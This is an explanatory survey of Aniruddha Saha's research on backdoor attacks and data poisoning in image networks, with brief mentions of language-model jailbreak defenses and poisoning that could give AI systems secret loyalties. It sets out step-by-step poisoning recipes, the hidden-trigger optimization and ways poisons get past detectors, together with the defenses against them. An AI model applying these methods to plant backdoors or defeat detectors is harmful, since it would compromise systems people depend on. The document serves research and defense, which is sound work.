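# Aniruddha Saha's research on backdoor attacks, data poisoning and jailbreak defenses

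## Who Aniruddha Saha is, and what a backdoor attack is

Aniruddha Saha is a machine learning researcher who mainly studies backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, the attacker tampers with a model's training so that the model works normally until a chosen signal, called the trigger, appears in its input. The model then gives the output the attacker wants. From 2019, as a PhD student at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), Saha studied backdoor attacks on image recognition models and defenses against them. From 2023, as a postdoc at the University of Maryland, College Park, they contributed to a larger group's papers on language models, including a study of defenses against jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to answer requests it was trained to refuse.

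Before the PhD, Saha was a software engineer in a group working on memory chips at Samsung's research institute in Bangalore. At UMBC their adviser was Hamed Pirsiavash, and they interned at the computer vision company Matroid, at Amazon Rekognition (Amazon's image analysis service) and at the Bosch Center for AI. They defended their dissertation, *Backdoor Attacks in Computer Vision* (2022), on 18 November 2022. UMBC's notice, *PhD Defense* (2022), lists four research questions: whether practical backdoor attacks are possible, whether it is safe to train on large amounts of public data, whether one method can detect backdoors in many different networks, and whether a network's architecture affects its resistance. It also lists the committee members, including Tom Goldstein of College Park, who became Saha's postdoctoral adviser.

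Saha's postdoc has ended. The University of Maryland's *Current Students* page described it in the past tense in June 2024, and a copy of Saha's homepage stored in December 2025 says at the top that they are looking for a job in academia or industry. No newer position had turned up by December 2026.

Nearly all of this work is joint, and Saha's share in it varies. Saha is first author of most of the image papers and between fifth and tenth author on the five language model papers, according to dblp's *Aniruddha Saha* page, which lists publications up to April 2024. Saha has also given technical talks, including one at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi in April 2023. The slides for that talk, *Backdoor Attacks in Computer Vision* (2023), list robustness, fairness, privacy and explainability as future directions. Searches found no interview, post or talk in which Saha discusses AI policy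 or the wider risks of AI, so their public views on those subjects are available only through co-authored papers.

### Tampering with the input and tampering with the training

Developers train an image classifier on thousands of pictures, each labeled with a category. A training algorithm adjusts the classifier's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until its answers match the labels. The classifier then sorts pictures it has never seen, a stage researchers call test time. An attacker can intervene during training or at test time.

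An evasion attack leaves a network's training alone and alters its input at test time, with noise too faint for a person to notice, or with a printed sticker or a patterned shirt. This requires some control over the input, which attackers often lack. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang et al., 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit the competitor's messages but can send their own to people inside an organization, and some of those messages may end up in the filter's training data.

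That second route is data poisoning, which means tampering with some of a model's training data to change how the model behaves. *Securing AI Systems* (2025), a guide to known attacks, distinguishes untargeted poisoning, which lowers a model's accuracy generally, from targeted poisoning, which causes errors only on particular inputs. Untargeted poisoning is easier to notice because the model's general performance gets worse.

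In a backdoor attack, the attacker plants an association with a trigger during training and exploits it at test time by presenting that trigger. Attackers usually plant it by poisoning the training data, but a contractor who trains the network for a customer could also alter the training settings or edit the weights directly. The dissertation's example is a self-driving car that works accurately for days, then fails to detect a pedestrian when the attacker activates the backdoor.

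The trigger can be almost anything. In *Backdoor Attacks in Computer Vision*, slides for a talk at Johns Hopkins University, Saha (2022) stressed that it need not be a specially optimized patch. A backdoored network has learned to respond to the trigger, so any simple pattern will work. For an adversarial sticker, by contrast, the attacker must compute a pattern that exploits a weakness already present in a network without a backdoor.

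### BadNets and the stop sign

Neural network backdoors go back to at least 2013, but the review *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) dates their spread to 2017 and credits it to work by Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg at New York University. Their paper, *BadNets* (2017), starts from the fact that training a large network is expensive, so many users pay someone else to do it or download a network that is already trained. The paper considers a customer who keeps a private set of test images and accepts the network only if it reaches a required accuracy on them. The attacker has to meet that requirement without seeing the images.

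Their best-known demonstration uses American traffic signs. The source category, meaning the true category of the images to be misclassified, is stop signs. The target category, the one the attacker wants predicted, is speed-limit signs. The recipe has three steps:

1. Take some training pictures of stop signs and paste a small image, about the size of a Post-it note, onto each sign.
2. Label these altered pictures as speed-limit signs.
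3. Train the network on the altered pictures together with the ordinary ones.

Training rewards the network for matching labels. On ordinary pictures, it can do this only by learning what signs look like. On the altered pictures, the pasted image is the only dependable clue to the label, so the network learns to use that too. Gu and colleagues tried three triggers (a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower) and compared the results with those of a network trained only on unaltered pictures.

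| Network | Accuracy on clean signs, average | Accuracy on clean speed-limit signs | Stop signs with trigger read as speed limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

They also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. This was only one photograph, but it showed that the trigger could work outside a digitally edited test set.

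In *BadNets* the attacker runs the training. Later in 2017, Chen, Liu and colleagues studied a weaker attacker in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*. This attacker has no access to the learning system and can only slip a few examples into its training data. The victim then trains the network and unknowingly builds in the backdoor. About 50 poisoned examples were enough. Most of Saha's attack papers are based on this version of the threat, in which the victim does the training.

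A victim may also start from a network that already contains a backdoor and fine-tune it, which means training the whole network or only its last layers further for a new task. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network for American signs and retrained its final layers on clean pictures of Swedish signs. Accuracy on clean Swedish signs was 74.9%, slightly better than the 72.7% of a network that had never contained a backdoor. With the trigger present, it fell to 61.6%. When they first multiplied the input weights of the neurons that respond to the trigger by 20, accuracy fell to 45.1% with the trigger and 68.3% on clean signs. The backdoor therefore survived fine-tuning in a weakened form, causing errors in general but no longer steering the network toward one chosen answer.

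The technique has since spread to video, 3D scans and text. The Berkman Klein Center's *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026) announced a scanner for backdoors in language models. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) discussed poisoning as a way to give advanced AI systems secret loyalties.

### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Every backdoor study has to report at least two numbers. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that produce the result the attacker wants. In the stop sign example, it is the share of stop signs with the trigger that the network classifies as speed limit signs.

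Either number alone can be misleading. A broken network that classified every sign as a speed limit would have an attack success rate of 100%, but no customer would accept it. Gu and colleagues cite a roughly similar earlier attack, in which poisoning 10% of the training data made the network misclassify a chosen category 99% of the time. An ordinary validation test would have exposed it. High clean accuracy doesn't show whether a network has a backdoor, because the clean test images don't contain the trigger. Training accuracy doesn't show this either, since, as *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) points out, a backdoored model has low error on the corrupted training set as well as on clean new data.

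The same pattern appears in simpler methods than neural networks. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) covers both, using small pictures of handwritten digits and clothing, and reports attack success rates between 96.7% and 100%. On the clothing pictures, clean accuracy fell by at most 3.3 percentage points. Flipping labels without adding a trigger, by contrast, visibly damaged ordinary performance.

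The backdoor with the bomb trigger lowered the traffic sign network's average accuracy on clean images by only 2.9 points, but it lowered accuracy on clean speed-limit signs by 12 points, so a customer who checked each category separately might have become suspicious. A sticker could also cause mistakes just by covering part of a sign, so *BadNets* compares the backdoored network with one trained normally, using an attack meant to cause any wrong answer. With the yellow square present, the normal network still classified 82.0% of signs correctly, while the backdoored one classified 1.3% correctly. Nearly all of the damage therefore came from the poisoned training.

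### Clean labels and Poison Frogs

In his talks, Saha identifies two weaknesses in the *BadNets* attack. The poisoned pictures have wrong labels, and the trigger is plainly visible in them. Someone looking through the training data could discover the attack by finding a stop sign with a yellow square on it, labeled as a speed limit sign. The wrong labels are also a practical obstacle because in many projects the developer's own staff assign the labels, so an attacker who can contribute pictures can't choose their labels.

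*Poison Frogs*, on which Goldstein was the last author, removed the first weakness. It introduced "clean-label" attacks, in which the poisoned training examples have labels that look correct to a person who inspects them. An attacker could leave such images on the web and wait for a data-collection program to pick them up. The attack makes the model misclassify one particular image that the attacker chose in advance. It uses no trigger, and the attacker never has to alter that image.

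The method depends on feature space, the internal numerical representation in which a network places inputs it treats as similar close together. In *Poison Frogs* this is the list of numbers produced by the network's second-to-last layer, written f(x) for an image x. Suppose the attacker wants a certain photograph of a fish, t, to be classified as a dog. They take an ordinary photograph of a dog, b, and search for a poison image p that satisfies

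$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|f(x) - f(t)\|_2^2 + \beta\,\|x - b\|_2^2$$

The first term measures how far the image is from the fish in feature space, and the second measures how far its pixels are from those of the dog photograph. β sets the balance between the two. The paper calls t the "target", though in backdoor terminology the target category here is dog. The search starts from b and alternates between moving the image toward the fish in feature space and pulling its pixels back toward the dog. The resulting image still looks like a dog to a person, but the network represents it much as it does the fish.

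A human annotator correctly labels the poison image "dog". Fine-tuning the last layer then rotates the decision boundary, the surface separating the two categories in feature space, by 23 degrees on average to put the poison on the dog side. The unmodified fish photograph lies next to the poison in feature space, so it ends up on the dog side too.

Shafahi and colleagues ran this experiment 1,099 times, once for each test image, with one poison per run. The attack succeeded every time, and average test accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points from 99.5%. They attribute much of this success to the set-up. The layer being retrained had 2,048 adjustable weights and only 1,801 training examples, so it was certain to fit every example, including the poison.

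Retraining the whole network made the attack much harder, because the early layers adjusted until the poison no longer resembled the fish in feature space, and a single poison failed. The solution was to make many poisons from different base images and blend the chosen image into each at 30% opacity. With 50 poisons, the attack worked about 60% of the time on one pair of categories, birds and dogs, in a small network that started from already trained weights. This kind of attack did not succeed against networks trained from scratch until *MetaPoison* (2020), which replaced the feature-space search with a different optimization method.

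*Poison Frogs* also assumes that the attacker knows the victim's starting network and its weights, which is plausible when the victim fine-tunes a popular public model. Its more basic limit is that each attack targets one photograph and has no effect on others, whereas a *BadNets* trigger works on pictures the attacker has never seen. Saha compared the available attacks on these points in the Delhi slides. A 2018 method by Turner and colleagues had combined correct labels with a reusable trigger, but the trigger was still visible in the training images. In their paper on hidden triggers, released in 2019, Saha, Akshayvarun Subramanya and Pirsiavash aimed to hide the trigger in those images.

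## Hidden triggers and a test for backdoored networks, 2019–2020

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, combined the reusable trigger of BadNets with the feature-space method of Poison Frogs. Their poisoned images are clean-label, so each one looks like an ordinary picture from the target category, but its representation inside the network is close to that of a source image with the trigger pasted on. The network learns to respond to a trigger that appears in none of its training images, and the attacker can keep the trigger secret until using it.

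Saha was the first author. The paper assumes that a victim downloads a pre-trained network and fine-tunes it on pictures collected from the web, some of which the attacker has planted.

### How the poisons move the boundary

To make a poison z, the attacker takes an image t from the target category and an image from the source category, and pastes the trigger onto the source image to get s̃. They then solve

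$$\arg\min_z \; \|f(z) - f(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|z - t\|_\infty < \epsilon$$

As in Poison Frogs, f gives an image's position in feature space. The first expression is the squared distance in feature space between the poison and the source image with the trigger. The constraint keeps every color value of every pixel within ε of its value in t. Saha and colleagues mostly set ε to 16, on a scale from 0 to 255. Poison Frogs only penalized large pixel changes, but here the constraint rules out any change larger than ε. The letter t now stands for a picture that the poison has to resemble, whereas in Poison Frogs it stood for the one photograph the attacker wanted the network to misclassify.

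A toy example shows why training on such images creates a backdoor. Suppose the network describes each picture with a single number. Source images sit at 2 and target images at 8, so a classifier that separates them puts its boundary at 5. Pasting the trigger onto a source image moves it from 2 to 4, which is on the source side of the boundary, so a clean classifier labels it correctly. The attacker then adds poisons, which look like target images and have the target label but sit at 4. To fit all the labels, the classifier has to move its boundary to about 3. It still classifies clean images at 2 and 8 correctly, so the victim's accuracy check doesn't reveal the backdoor. But a source image with the trigger sits at 4, so the classifier now labels it as a target.

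Real feature spaces have thousands of dimensions, and the images in a category are spread out across them. The boundary therefore places only some of the source images with triggers in the target category.

A poison made from one source image, with the trigger in one position, might work only for that image and position. To make the attack general, Saha and colleagues computed a set of poisons together. At each step, they drew new source images at random, pasted the trigger at random positions, paired each poison with a nearby triggered image in feature space, and moved the poison a little closer to it. Changing the images and positions kept the poisons from fitting the details of any one picture. The one-to-one pairing spread the poisons across the region that triggered source images occupy, so the boundary had to move for the whole region. New source images with the trigger tend to land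 in the same region.

### What the attack achieved

The main experiment used AlexNet, an image network from 2012, and ten random pairs of categories from ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. One pair was coffeepots and Scottish deerhounds. For each pair, Saha and colleagues added 100 poisons to 800 clean target images and retrained only the network's last layer to tell the two categories apart. The trigger was a small square of random colors covering less than 2% of the picture. They tested it on source images that had not been used to make the poisons or train the classifier, placing it at ten random positions in each image.

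Clean accuracy was 98.2%, against 99.3% for a network trained without poisons. On source images with the trigger, accuracy was 43.7%. The clean network still classified 98.7% of such images correctly, so the trigger was not simply covering up the object. With only two categories, every misclassified source image lands in the target category, which makes the attack success rate 56.3%. Saha and colleagues also ran the BadNets attack, with its visible triggers and wrong labels, in the same set-up:

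| Poisons added | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with trigger, hidden-trigger attack | Accuracy with trigger, BadNets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 98.8% | 60.5% | 55.5% |
| 100 | 98.2% | 43.7% | 42.4% |
| 200 | 97.6% | 30.0% | 27.0% |
| 400 | 96.1% | 21.4% | 22.3% |

Hiding the trigger therefore weakened the attack very little here. Results varied between pairs with a standard deviation of about 15 points, far larger than the gap between the two attacks. Halving the width of the square raised accuracy with the trigger to 63.0%, and doubling it lowered accuracy to 11.8%, partly because a large square can hide the object.

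The paper also tests a defense called spectral signatures, which Tran, Li and Madry had proposed in 2018. The defender computes the features of all the training images in a category and finds the direction in feature space along which they vary most. Each image gets an outlier score based on how far out it lies along that direction, and the defender deletes the highest-scoring images. This works if the poisons form a cluster of their own, as mislabeled images often do.

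Saha and colleagues gave the defense the category that contained the poisons, which made its task easier. The defense removed 135 of the category's 900 images. In eight of the ten pairs, it removed no poisons. In the other two, it removed 55 and 8 of the 100 poisons. Deleting 135 images at random would have removed about 15, so in most pairs the poisons looked more typical of the category than the genuine images did. This is strong evidence against that defense at its default setting, but the paper tests no other.

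In the same paper, Saha and colleagues found that retraining more of the network weakened the attack. They tested this with a set of poisons made using an earlier layer's features. Accuracy with the trigger rose from 50.4% when they retrained only the last layer to 64.6% when they retrained all three fully connected layers (the final layers, which turn image features into a category), because the features that the poisons relied on could change during training.

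More categories also made the attack harder. In a 20-category classifier, it succeeded on 69.3% of images from a chosen source category, but only 30.7% when the trigger had to work on every category. In a 1,000-category classifier, 400 poisoned images gave a success rate of 36%, and 1,000 gave 63.4%.

### Does it survive realistic training?

These experiments favor the attacker, who knows the victim's exact starting network and can count on most of it staying fixed. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) tested how much such assumptions matter. They first reproduced several attacks in conditions close to those in the original papers, then changed one condition at a time. Their tests used CIFAR-10, a standard set of 60,000 small images in ten categories.

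| Conditions for the hidden-trigger attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Close to the original CIFAR-10 experiment | 69% |
| ResNet-18, a more modern network, in place of AlexNet | 18% |
| Standard data normalization and augmentation | 11% |
| Poisons made with AlexNet, victim uses ResNet-18 | 2% |

Augmentation means training the network on randomly cropped and flipped copies of its pictures. Nearly everyone who trains image networks does this, so the drop to 11% is especially damaging. Each figure comes from 100 trials and has a standard error of up to five percentage points.

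The attack also failed almost completely when the victim trained a network from scratch, with a success rate of 2.67%. This is probably because the poisons exploit one feature space, and a network that starts from random weights builds a different one. Schwarzschild and colleagues used a smaller trigger and a pixel limit of 8 instead of 16 in that test, so the result is not directly comparable with the 69%. Other attacks were just as fragile, with Poison Frogs falling from 92% to 4% on ResNet-18.

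They also looked at how many poisons an attacker could realistically plant. In Google image searches for the ten CIFAR-10 categories, the most common website supplied between 5 and 14 of the first 100 results. In Saha's main experiment, one in nine images in the target category was a poison, which falls within that range. But in a data set with 1,000 categories, poisoning a tenth of one category would change only 0.01% of the data.

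A later hidden-trigger attack, *Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021), does work on networks trained from scratch. Saha was not an author. Sleeper Agent makes subtle changes to correctly labeled images so that training on them pushes the network's weights in roughly the direction the attacker wants, rather than matching features. With 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images poisoned, it averaged 80.47% success over three kinds of network. The hidden-trigger attack of Saha and colleagues averaged 4.09% on the same category pairs. On ImageNet, Sleeper Agent reached 44% with only 0.05% of the images poisoned.

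Those CIFAR-10 results assume that the attacker knows the network's design but not its weights. When the attacker prepared the poisons on one ResNet-18 and the victim used another design, success averaged about 30%. Using several designs to prepare the poisons raised this to 53.6%, even though the victim's design was not among them. Souri and colleagues warn that the attack worked on anywhere from very few images to nearly all of them, depending on the categories.

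Saha returned to the problem as the fifth of ten authors on a paper that combines poisoning with an image generator. Earlier attacks altered photographs picked from existing data. Souri, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *Generating Potent Poisons and Backdoors from Scratch with Guided Diffusion*, instead generated the starting pictures with a diffusion model, a program that turns random noise into an image step by step. They steered it slightly toward pictures that would make effective poisons, and then applied an existing attack. With 50 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the success rates on networks trained from scratch were:

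- 1.27% for the 2020 hidden-trigger attack
- 29.11% for Sleeper Agent
- 47.71% for the new method

The generated pictures also helped the older attack in the fine-tuning setting it was designed for, raising its success from 1.54% to 17.58%.

Spectral signatures cut the attack's success rate from 47.71% to 16.21% and lowered clean accuracy by only two points, which many developers would consider a good trade. Souri, Bansal and colleagues are therefore generous in describing their attacks as getting past all seven defenses they tried. Their check that the pictures keep their correct labels is also incomplete, because the people who classified 96.8% of the generated pictures correctly, against 93% of natural ones, saw the starting pictures and not the finished poisons. The attacker also needs most of the victim's training set to train the generator, which is a practical obstacle.

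Three papers report that the 2020 attack almost never works on a network trained from scratch. They are not fully independent, since Tom Goldstein is an author of all three, but the finding is hard to dispute because Saha is an author of the last one. The attack's lasting contribution is the idea that a trigger can stay out of the training data entirely, which Sleeper Agent and the diffusion method both kept.

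### Litmus patterns for suspicious networks

Spectral signatures don't help someone who downloads a trained network, because that person has no training data to inspect. Wang and colleagues published a method for this situation, Neural Cleanse, in 2019. For each category, the defender searches for the smallest pattern that makes the network classify clean images of other categories as that category. A backdoor gives the network a shortcut to its target category, so an unusually small pattern is a warning sign. The search is slow and needs some clean images.

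Soheil Kolouri of HRL Laboratories, Saha and colleagues presented a much faster test in *Universal Litmus Patterns* at the CVPR conference in 2020. Kolouri and Saha were joint first authors. The test classifies whole networks as clean or backdoored. To build it, they trained a large collection of networks, half clean and half backdoored, and used it to learn a few artificial images that produce different outputs in the two kinds.

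Call the networks f₁ to f_N, and let c_n be 1 if network n has a backdoor and 0 if it doesn't. The patterns z₁ to z_M are ordinary inputs, the same size as the pictures that the networks accept. Each network turns each pattern into a list of scores, one per category, and a simple classifier h takes all these scores and estimates the probability of a backdoor. Training solves

$$\arg\min_{z,\,h} \; \sum_{n=1}^{N} L\big(h(f_n(z_1),\dots,f_n(z_M)),\, c_n\big) + \lambda \sum_{m=1}^{M} R(z_m)$$

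L is the penalty for misclassifying a network, R is a penalty that keeps the patterns smooth, and λ sets the weight of R. Training changes only the patterns and the classifier, not the networks. Because the two are trained together, the patterns come to produce the scores most informative to the classifier. For a traffic-sign network with 43 categories and ten patterns, h receives 430 numbers. Checking a new network then takes ten forward passes, or ten ordinary classifications. Kolouri and colleagues think the patterns work because each becomes a collage of trigger-like shapes, to which a backdoored network is likely to react.

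They trained about 2,000 networks for most data sets and 1,000 for CIFAR-10. The backdoors were BadNets-type. They used ten of 20 patch designs in the networks for training the detector and the other ten in the networks for testing it. The paper doesn't test the patterns on hidden-trigger poisons.

The results are AUC scores, where AUC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored network a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. The two baselines were a version of Neural Cleanse and a test that used random noise images in place of the learned patterns.

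| Data set and network type | Noise images, best result | Neural Cleanse version | One pattern | Five patterns | Ten patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.68 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GTSRB (German traffic signs), VGG | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| GTSRB, ResNet | 0.58 | not run | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Tiny-ImageNet (200 categories) | 0.61 | not run | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.92 |

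The noise baseline is the more informative one because it uses the same kind of classifier on the same networks. On MNIST, noise worked nearly as well as a learned pattern, so those backdoors must have been easy to spot. On the other data sets, noise was not much better than guessing, so learning the patterns was essential there.

The comparison with Neural Cleanse needs more caution because Kolouri and colleagues used their own simplified version, which assumed a known trigger size and dropped the part of the method that favors small patterns. The difference in speed is clearer. Their test took about 20 milliseconds per traffic-sign network, while Neural Cleanse took 30 minutes. The 20 milliseconds do not include the time spent training the thousand or more reference networks beforehand.

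The detector's patterns, when trained on one network design, still worked on others, though less well. When the triggers in the test networks were larger or smaller than those in training, AUC on traffic signs fell to between 0.80 and 0.83. In an adaptive attack, an attacker with full access to the patterns and classifier could train a backdoored network that passed as clean. These networks' outputs still differed from those of clean ones, so Kolouri and colleagues suggested that a more complex classifier might detect them, but left this for future work.

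### Later networks and later triggers

Detecting new patches of the same kind is a fairly easy test. Later in 2020, *Odyssey* introduced a more varied collection of clean and backdoored networks and reported poor results for litmus patterns, even when ten were used. It attributes this to the difficulty of finding patterns that work across different network designs. The paper was also promoting a rival detector, but its explanation fits the loss of accuracy that Kolouri and colleagues had already seen. In a very small test reported in *HaS-Nets* (2020), ten patterns caught both conventional backdoored networks but only one of eight networks with a weaker form of backdoor.

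Meanwhile, attackers began using triggers other than patches. *WaNet* (2021) slightly warps the whole image. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a patch, missed the WaNet backdoor on every data set in the paper. It also missed Sleeper Agent, although that attack does use a patch to trigger the backdoor.

Searches found no 2025 or 2026 test of litmus patterns against these newer triggers. The closest work is a large benchmark in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, where Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026) describe litmus patterns but don't test them. They ran Neural Cleanse on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks. It did well on BadNets patches and badly on more complex triggers. They give its overall detection rate as 45.33%, but their figures for the four separate data sets add up to 700 of the 1,200 backdoored networks, or 58%. It also raised false alarms on 13.81% of the clean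 networks.

Yu and colleagues report a 97.17% detection rate and a 0.95% false alarm rate for their detector, which uses only the weights in a network's last layer and takes about a millisecond. Like litmus patterns, it depends on a reference collection of clean and backdoored networks, which they used to choose its settings.

The US intelligence research agency IARPA spent several years on the same problem in a program called TrojAI. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that working backward to the trigger, as Neural Cleanse does, was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, though it still required a lot of computation. Methods that examine the weights were faster and did best on small models for which the defender had a reference collection. Both kinds of method needed substantial rework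 to move from images to language.

Reese and colleagues also describe "natural" trojans, which are weaknesses that a network learns from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit these much like a planted trigger. This complicates training a detector on networks labeled clean or backdoored, because some of the clean ones may also have exploitable shortcuts.

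## Unlabeled data, vision transformers and image patches, 2020–2023

The networks discussed so far give a whole picture one label. A self-driving car needs an object detector, which draws a box around each object in a scene and names it. In *Role of Spatial Context in Adversarial Robustness for Object Detection*, Saha, Subramanya and colleagues (2019) showed that a small patch in the corner of a picture can stop a detector from finding objects of a chosen category, even though the patch touches none of them. This is an evasion attack, which exploits a weakness already in the network. Saha and Subramanya, joint first authors, presented the work at a CVPR workshop in 2020.

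Saha and colleagues attacked YOLOv2, an object detector that is fast because it processes the whole picture in one pass. This also makes it vulnerable, because whether it finds a pedestrian depends partly on the surrounding scene. They placed a patch in the top-left corner, covering less than 6% of the picture, and adjusted its pixels until the detector missed the chosen category. They made one patch per category and tested it on new pictures. Mean average precision, a standard score that falls when a detector misses objects or raises false alarms, dropped from 76.85% to 56.24% over 20 categories. For aeroplanes it dropped from 79% to 30%, while for dining tables it hardly changed.

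As a defense, they penalized the detector during training whenever anything outside an object's box influenced its detection. This version scored 64.84% under attack and 76.09% on clean pictures, so it recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the attack while losing almost none on clean pictures. A cruder version, which narrowed the area of the picture that each detection could draw on, was immune to the patch but scored only about 60% with or without it, because the context that makes the detector vulnerable also provides a good deal of its accuracy.

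Saha returned to patches with researchers at the Bosch Center for AI in *Revisiting Image Classifier Training for Improved Certified Robust Defense against Adversarial Patches* (Saha, Yu and colleagues, 2023). Certified defenses guarantee a correct answer whatever the attacker draws on a patch of limited size. PatchCleanser, the best certified defense at the time, masks parts of the picture, so it needs a network that can classify masked pictures. Training the network on pictures masked in roughly the most damaging place raised the share of ImageNet pictures with a guaranteed correct answer from 58.1% to 62.3%, for a square patch covering 3% of the picture.

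### Poisoning data that has no labels

BadNets attaches wrong labels to pictures, and the hidden-trigger attack relies on the victim training with correct labels. Self-supervised learning uses no labels and takes its learning signal from the data itself, so developers can train on enormous collections of web pictures. One such network, SEER, learned from a billion public Instagram images, too many for anyone to inspect one by one. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker could plant a backdoor in data like this. Saha was the first author, and the paper was an oral presentation at CVPR 2022.

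Many self-supervised methods make two altered views of a picture by randomly cropping and recoloring it, then train the network to place both views close together in feature space. To do this well, the network has to detect whatever the views have in common, which is usually the object. The developer then trains a simple classifier on these features, using a small set of labeled pictures.

The attacker pastes a trigger only onto pictures of the target category, such as Rottweilers, and posts them on the web. Two views of a poisoned picture might show the dog's head and its back, but the trigger is a rigid square that looks nearly the same in both, so detecting it is an easy way to match the views. Since the square appears only on Rottweilers, the network learns to place it near them in feature space. The classifier then learns from labeled pictures, which can all be clean, that this region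 means "Rottweiler". A picture of a teapot with the trigger lands in the same region.

Unlike the hidden-trigger attack, this one leaves the trigger visible in the training images, so it relies on nobody inspecting them. But the attacker needs no knowledge of the victim's network or training settings.

Saha and colleagues tested the attack on ImageNet-100, which has about 127,000 training pictures in 100 categories. They pasted the trigger onto half of the target category's pictures, about 650, or 0.5% of the whole set. They repeated this for ten target categories, each with its own trigger, and trained the final classifier on 1% of the pictures with clean labels. Then they pasted the trigger onto all 5,000 validation pictures and counted false positives, meaning pictures from other categories that the classifier assigned to the target.

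| Training method | Accuracy on clean pictures, backdoored network | False positives with trigger, clean network | False positives with trigger, backdoored network |
|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | 61.6% | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | 60.1% | 13 | 830 |
| MoCo v2 | 50.1% | 23 | 461 |
| MAE | 64.6% | 13 | 82 |
| RotNet | 20.3% | 49 | 63 |
| Jigsaw | 20.2% | 47 | 58 |

BYOL's average of 1,442 false positives is about 29% of the validation pictures. The poisoned networks were at least as accurate on clean pictures as networks trained without poisons. The results varied widely by target. BYOL produced 3,682 false positives when the target was gas masks and 289 when it was vacuum cleaners, and with MSF the attack on Rottweilers failed completely.

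More clean labels did not help the victim. Saha and colleagues report in the paper's supplement that BYOL's average rose to 1,872 when the final classifier was trained on ten times as many labeled pictures. The classifier learns from the labels where the target category lies in feature space, and the trigger already lies in that region.

### Testing the explanation

Of the six methods in the table, only the first three pull two views together. Of the others, Jigsaw trains a network to put shuffled pieces of a picture in order, RotNet to tell how far a picture is rotated, and MAE to fill in hidden parts. The pattern fits the explanation, but Jigsaw and RotNet are weak evidence for it, because networks with 20% accuracy may be too poor to learn any such association. MAE is a better comparison because it was the most accurate of the six. However, it used a different architecture, and Saha and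 colleagues may have weakened the backdoor by fine-tuning the whole MAE network on clean pictures instead of adding a simple classifier.

They also tested another explanation, based on the fact that random cropping sometimes cuts the trigger out of one view. The network then has to match a dog with a square to a dog without one, and that alone might teach it to treat the square as a sign of the dog. They trained MoCo v2 with the trigger in only one view of each poisoned picture, and false positives fell from 461 to 52, compared with 23 for a clean network. The attack therefore depends almost entirely on having the trigger in both views, as their original explanation predicts.

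Poisoning more images also strengthened the attack. Poisoning 1% of the data, or every training image in the target category, raised MoCo v2's false positives to 1,683. At 0.05%, or about 65 images, the backdoored network behaved almost like a clean one.

Saha and colleagues' defense is knowledge distillation, in which a new "student" network learns to copy an existing one. The student sees only clean unlabeled pictures and learns to reproduce the original network's judgments of which pictures resemble each other. The trigger never appears, so the student has no occasion to copy the response to it. They tried this on the MoCo v2 networks with 1% poisoning:

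| Clean data used for distillation | Accuracy on clean pictures | False positives with trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No defense | 50.1% | 1,683 |
| 25% of ImageNet-100 | 44.6% | 38 |
| 10% | 38.3% | 45 |
| 5% | 32.1% | 54 |

The backdoor almost disappears in every case, but the trade-off is severe when clean data is scarce. Even the best result requires about 30,000 images the defender can trust, and people train on unlabeled web data because they don't have a large checked collection.

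### PatchSearch and CTRL

Ajinkya Tejankar, the attack paper's second author, then worked on a defense that needs no trusted data. Saha was not an author. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, call their method PatchSearch. It has these steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect data and group the pictures into 1,000 clusters by their features.
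2. In a sample of pictures, find the small region that does most to put each picture in its cluster.
3. Paste that region onto 1,000 other pictures and count how many switch to the same cluster. A piece of a dog moves few of them, but a trigger moves many.
4. Concentrate the search on the most suspicious clusters, then use the 20 highest-scoring regions to train a classifier that checks the whole data set for poisons.
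5. Delete what it finds and train a new network.

PatchSearch found about 98% of the poisoned images, and about 55% of the images it deleted were poisoned. Deleting the clean ones does little harm, because in one setting it removed only about 1,100 of 127,000 images in total. In one example, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 38.2% to 63.7%, close to the 64.6% of a clean network.

PatchSearch can find poisoned images only if the backdoor attack works. The attack was too weak on a small network trained with MoCo v2, so Tejankar and colleagues searched with a larger network that was easier to attack. They also found that mixing pieces of different images during training, a technique called i-CutMix, weakened the attack and improved accuracy on clean images.

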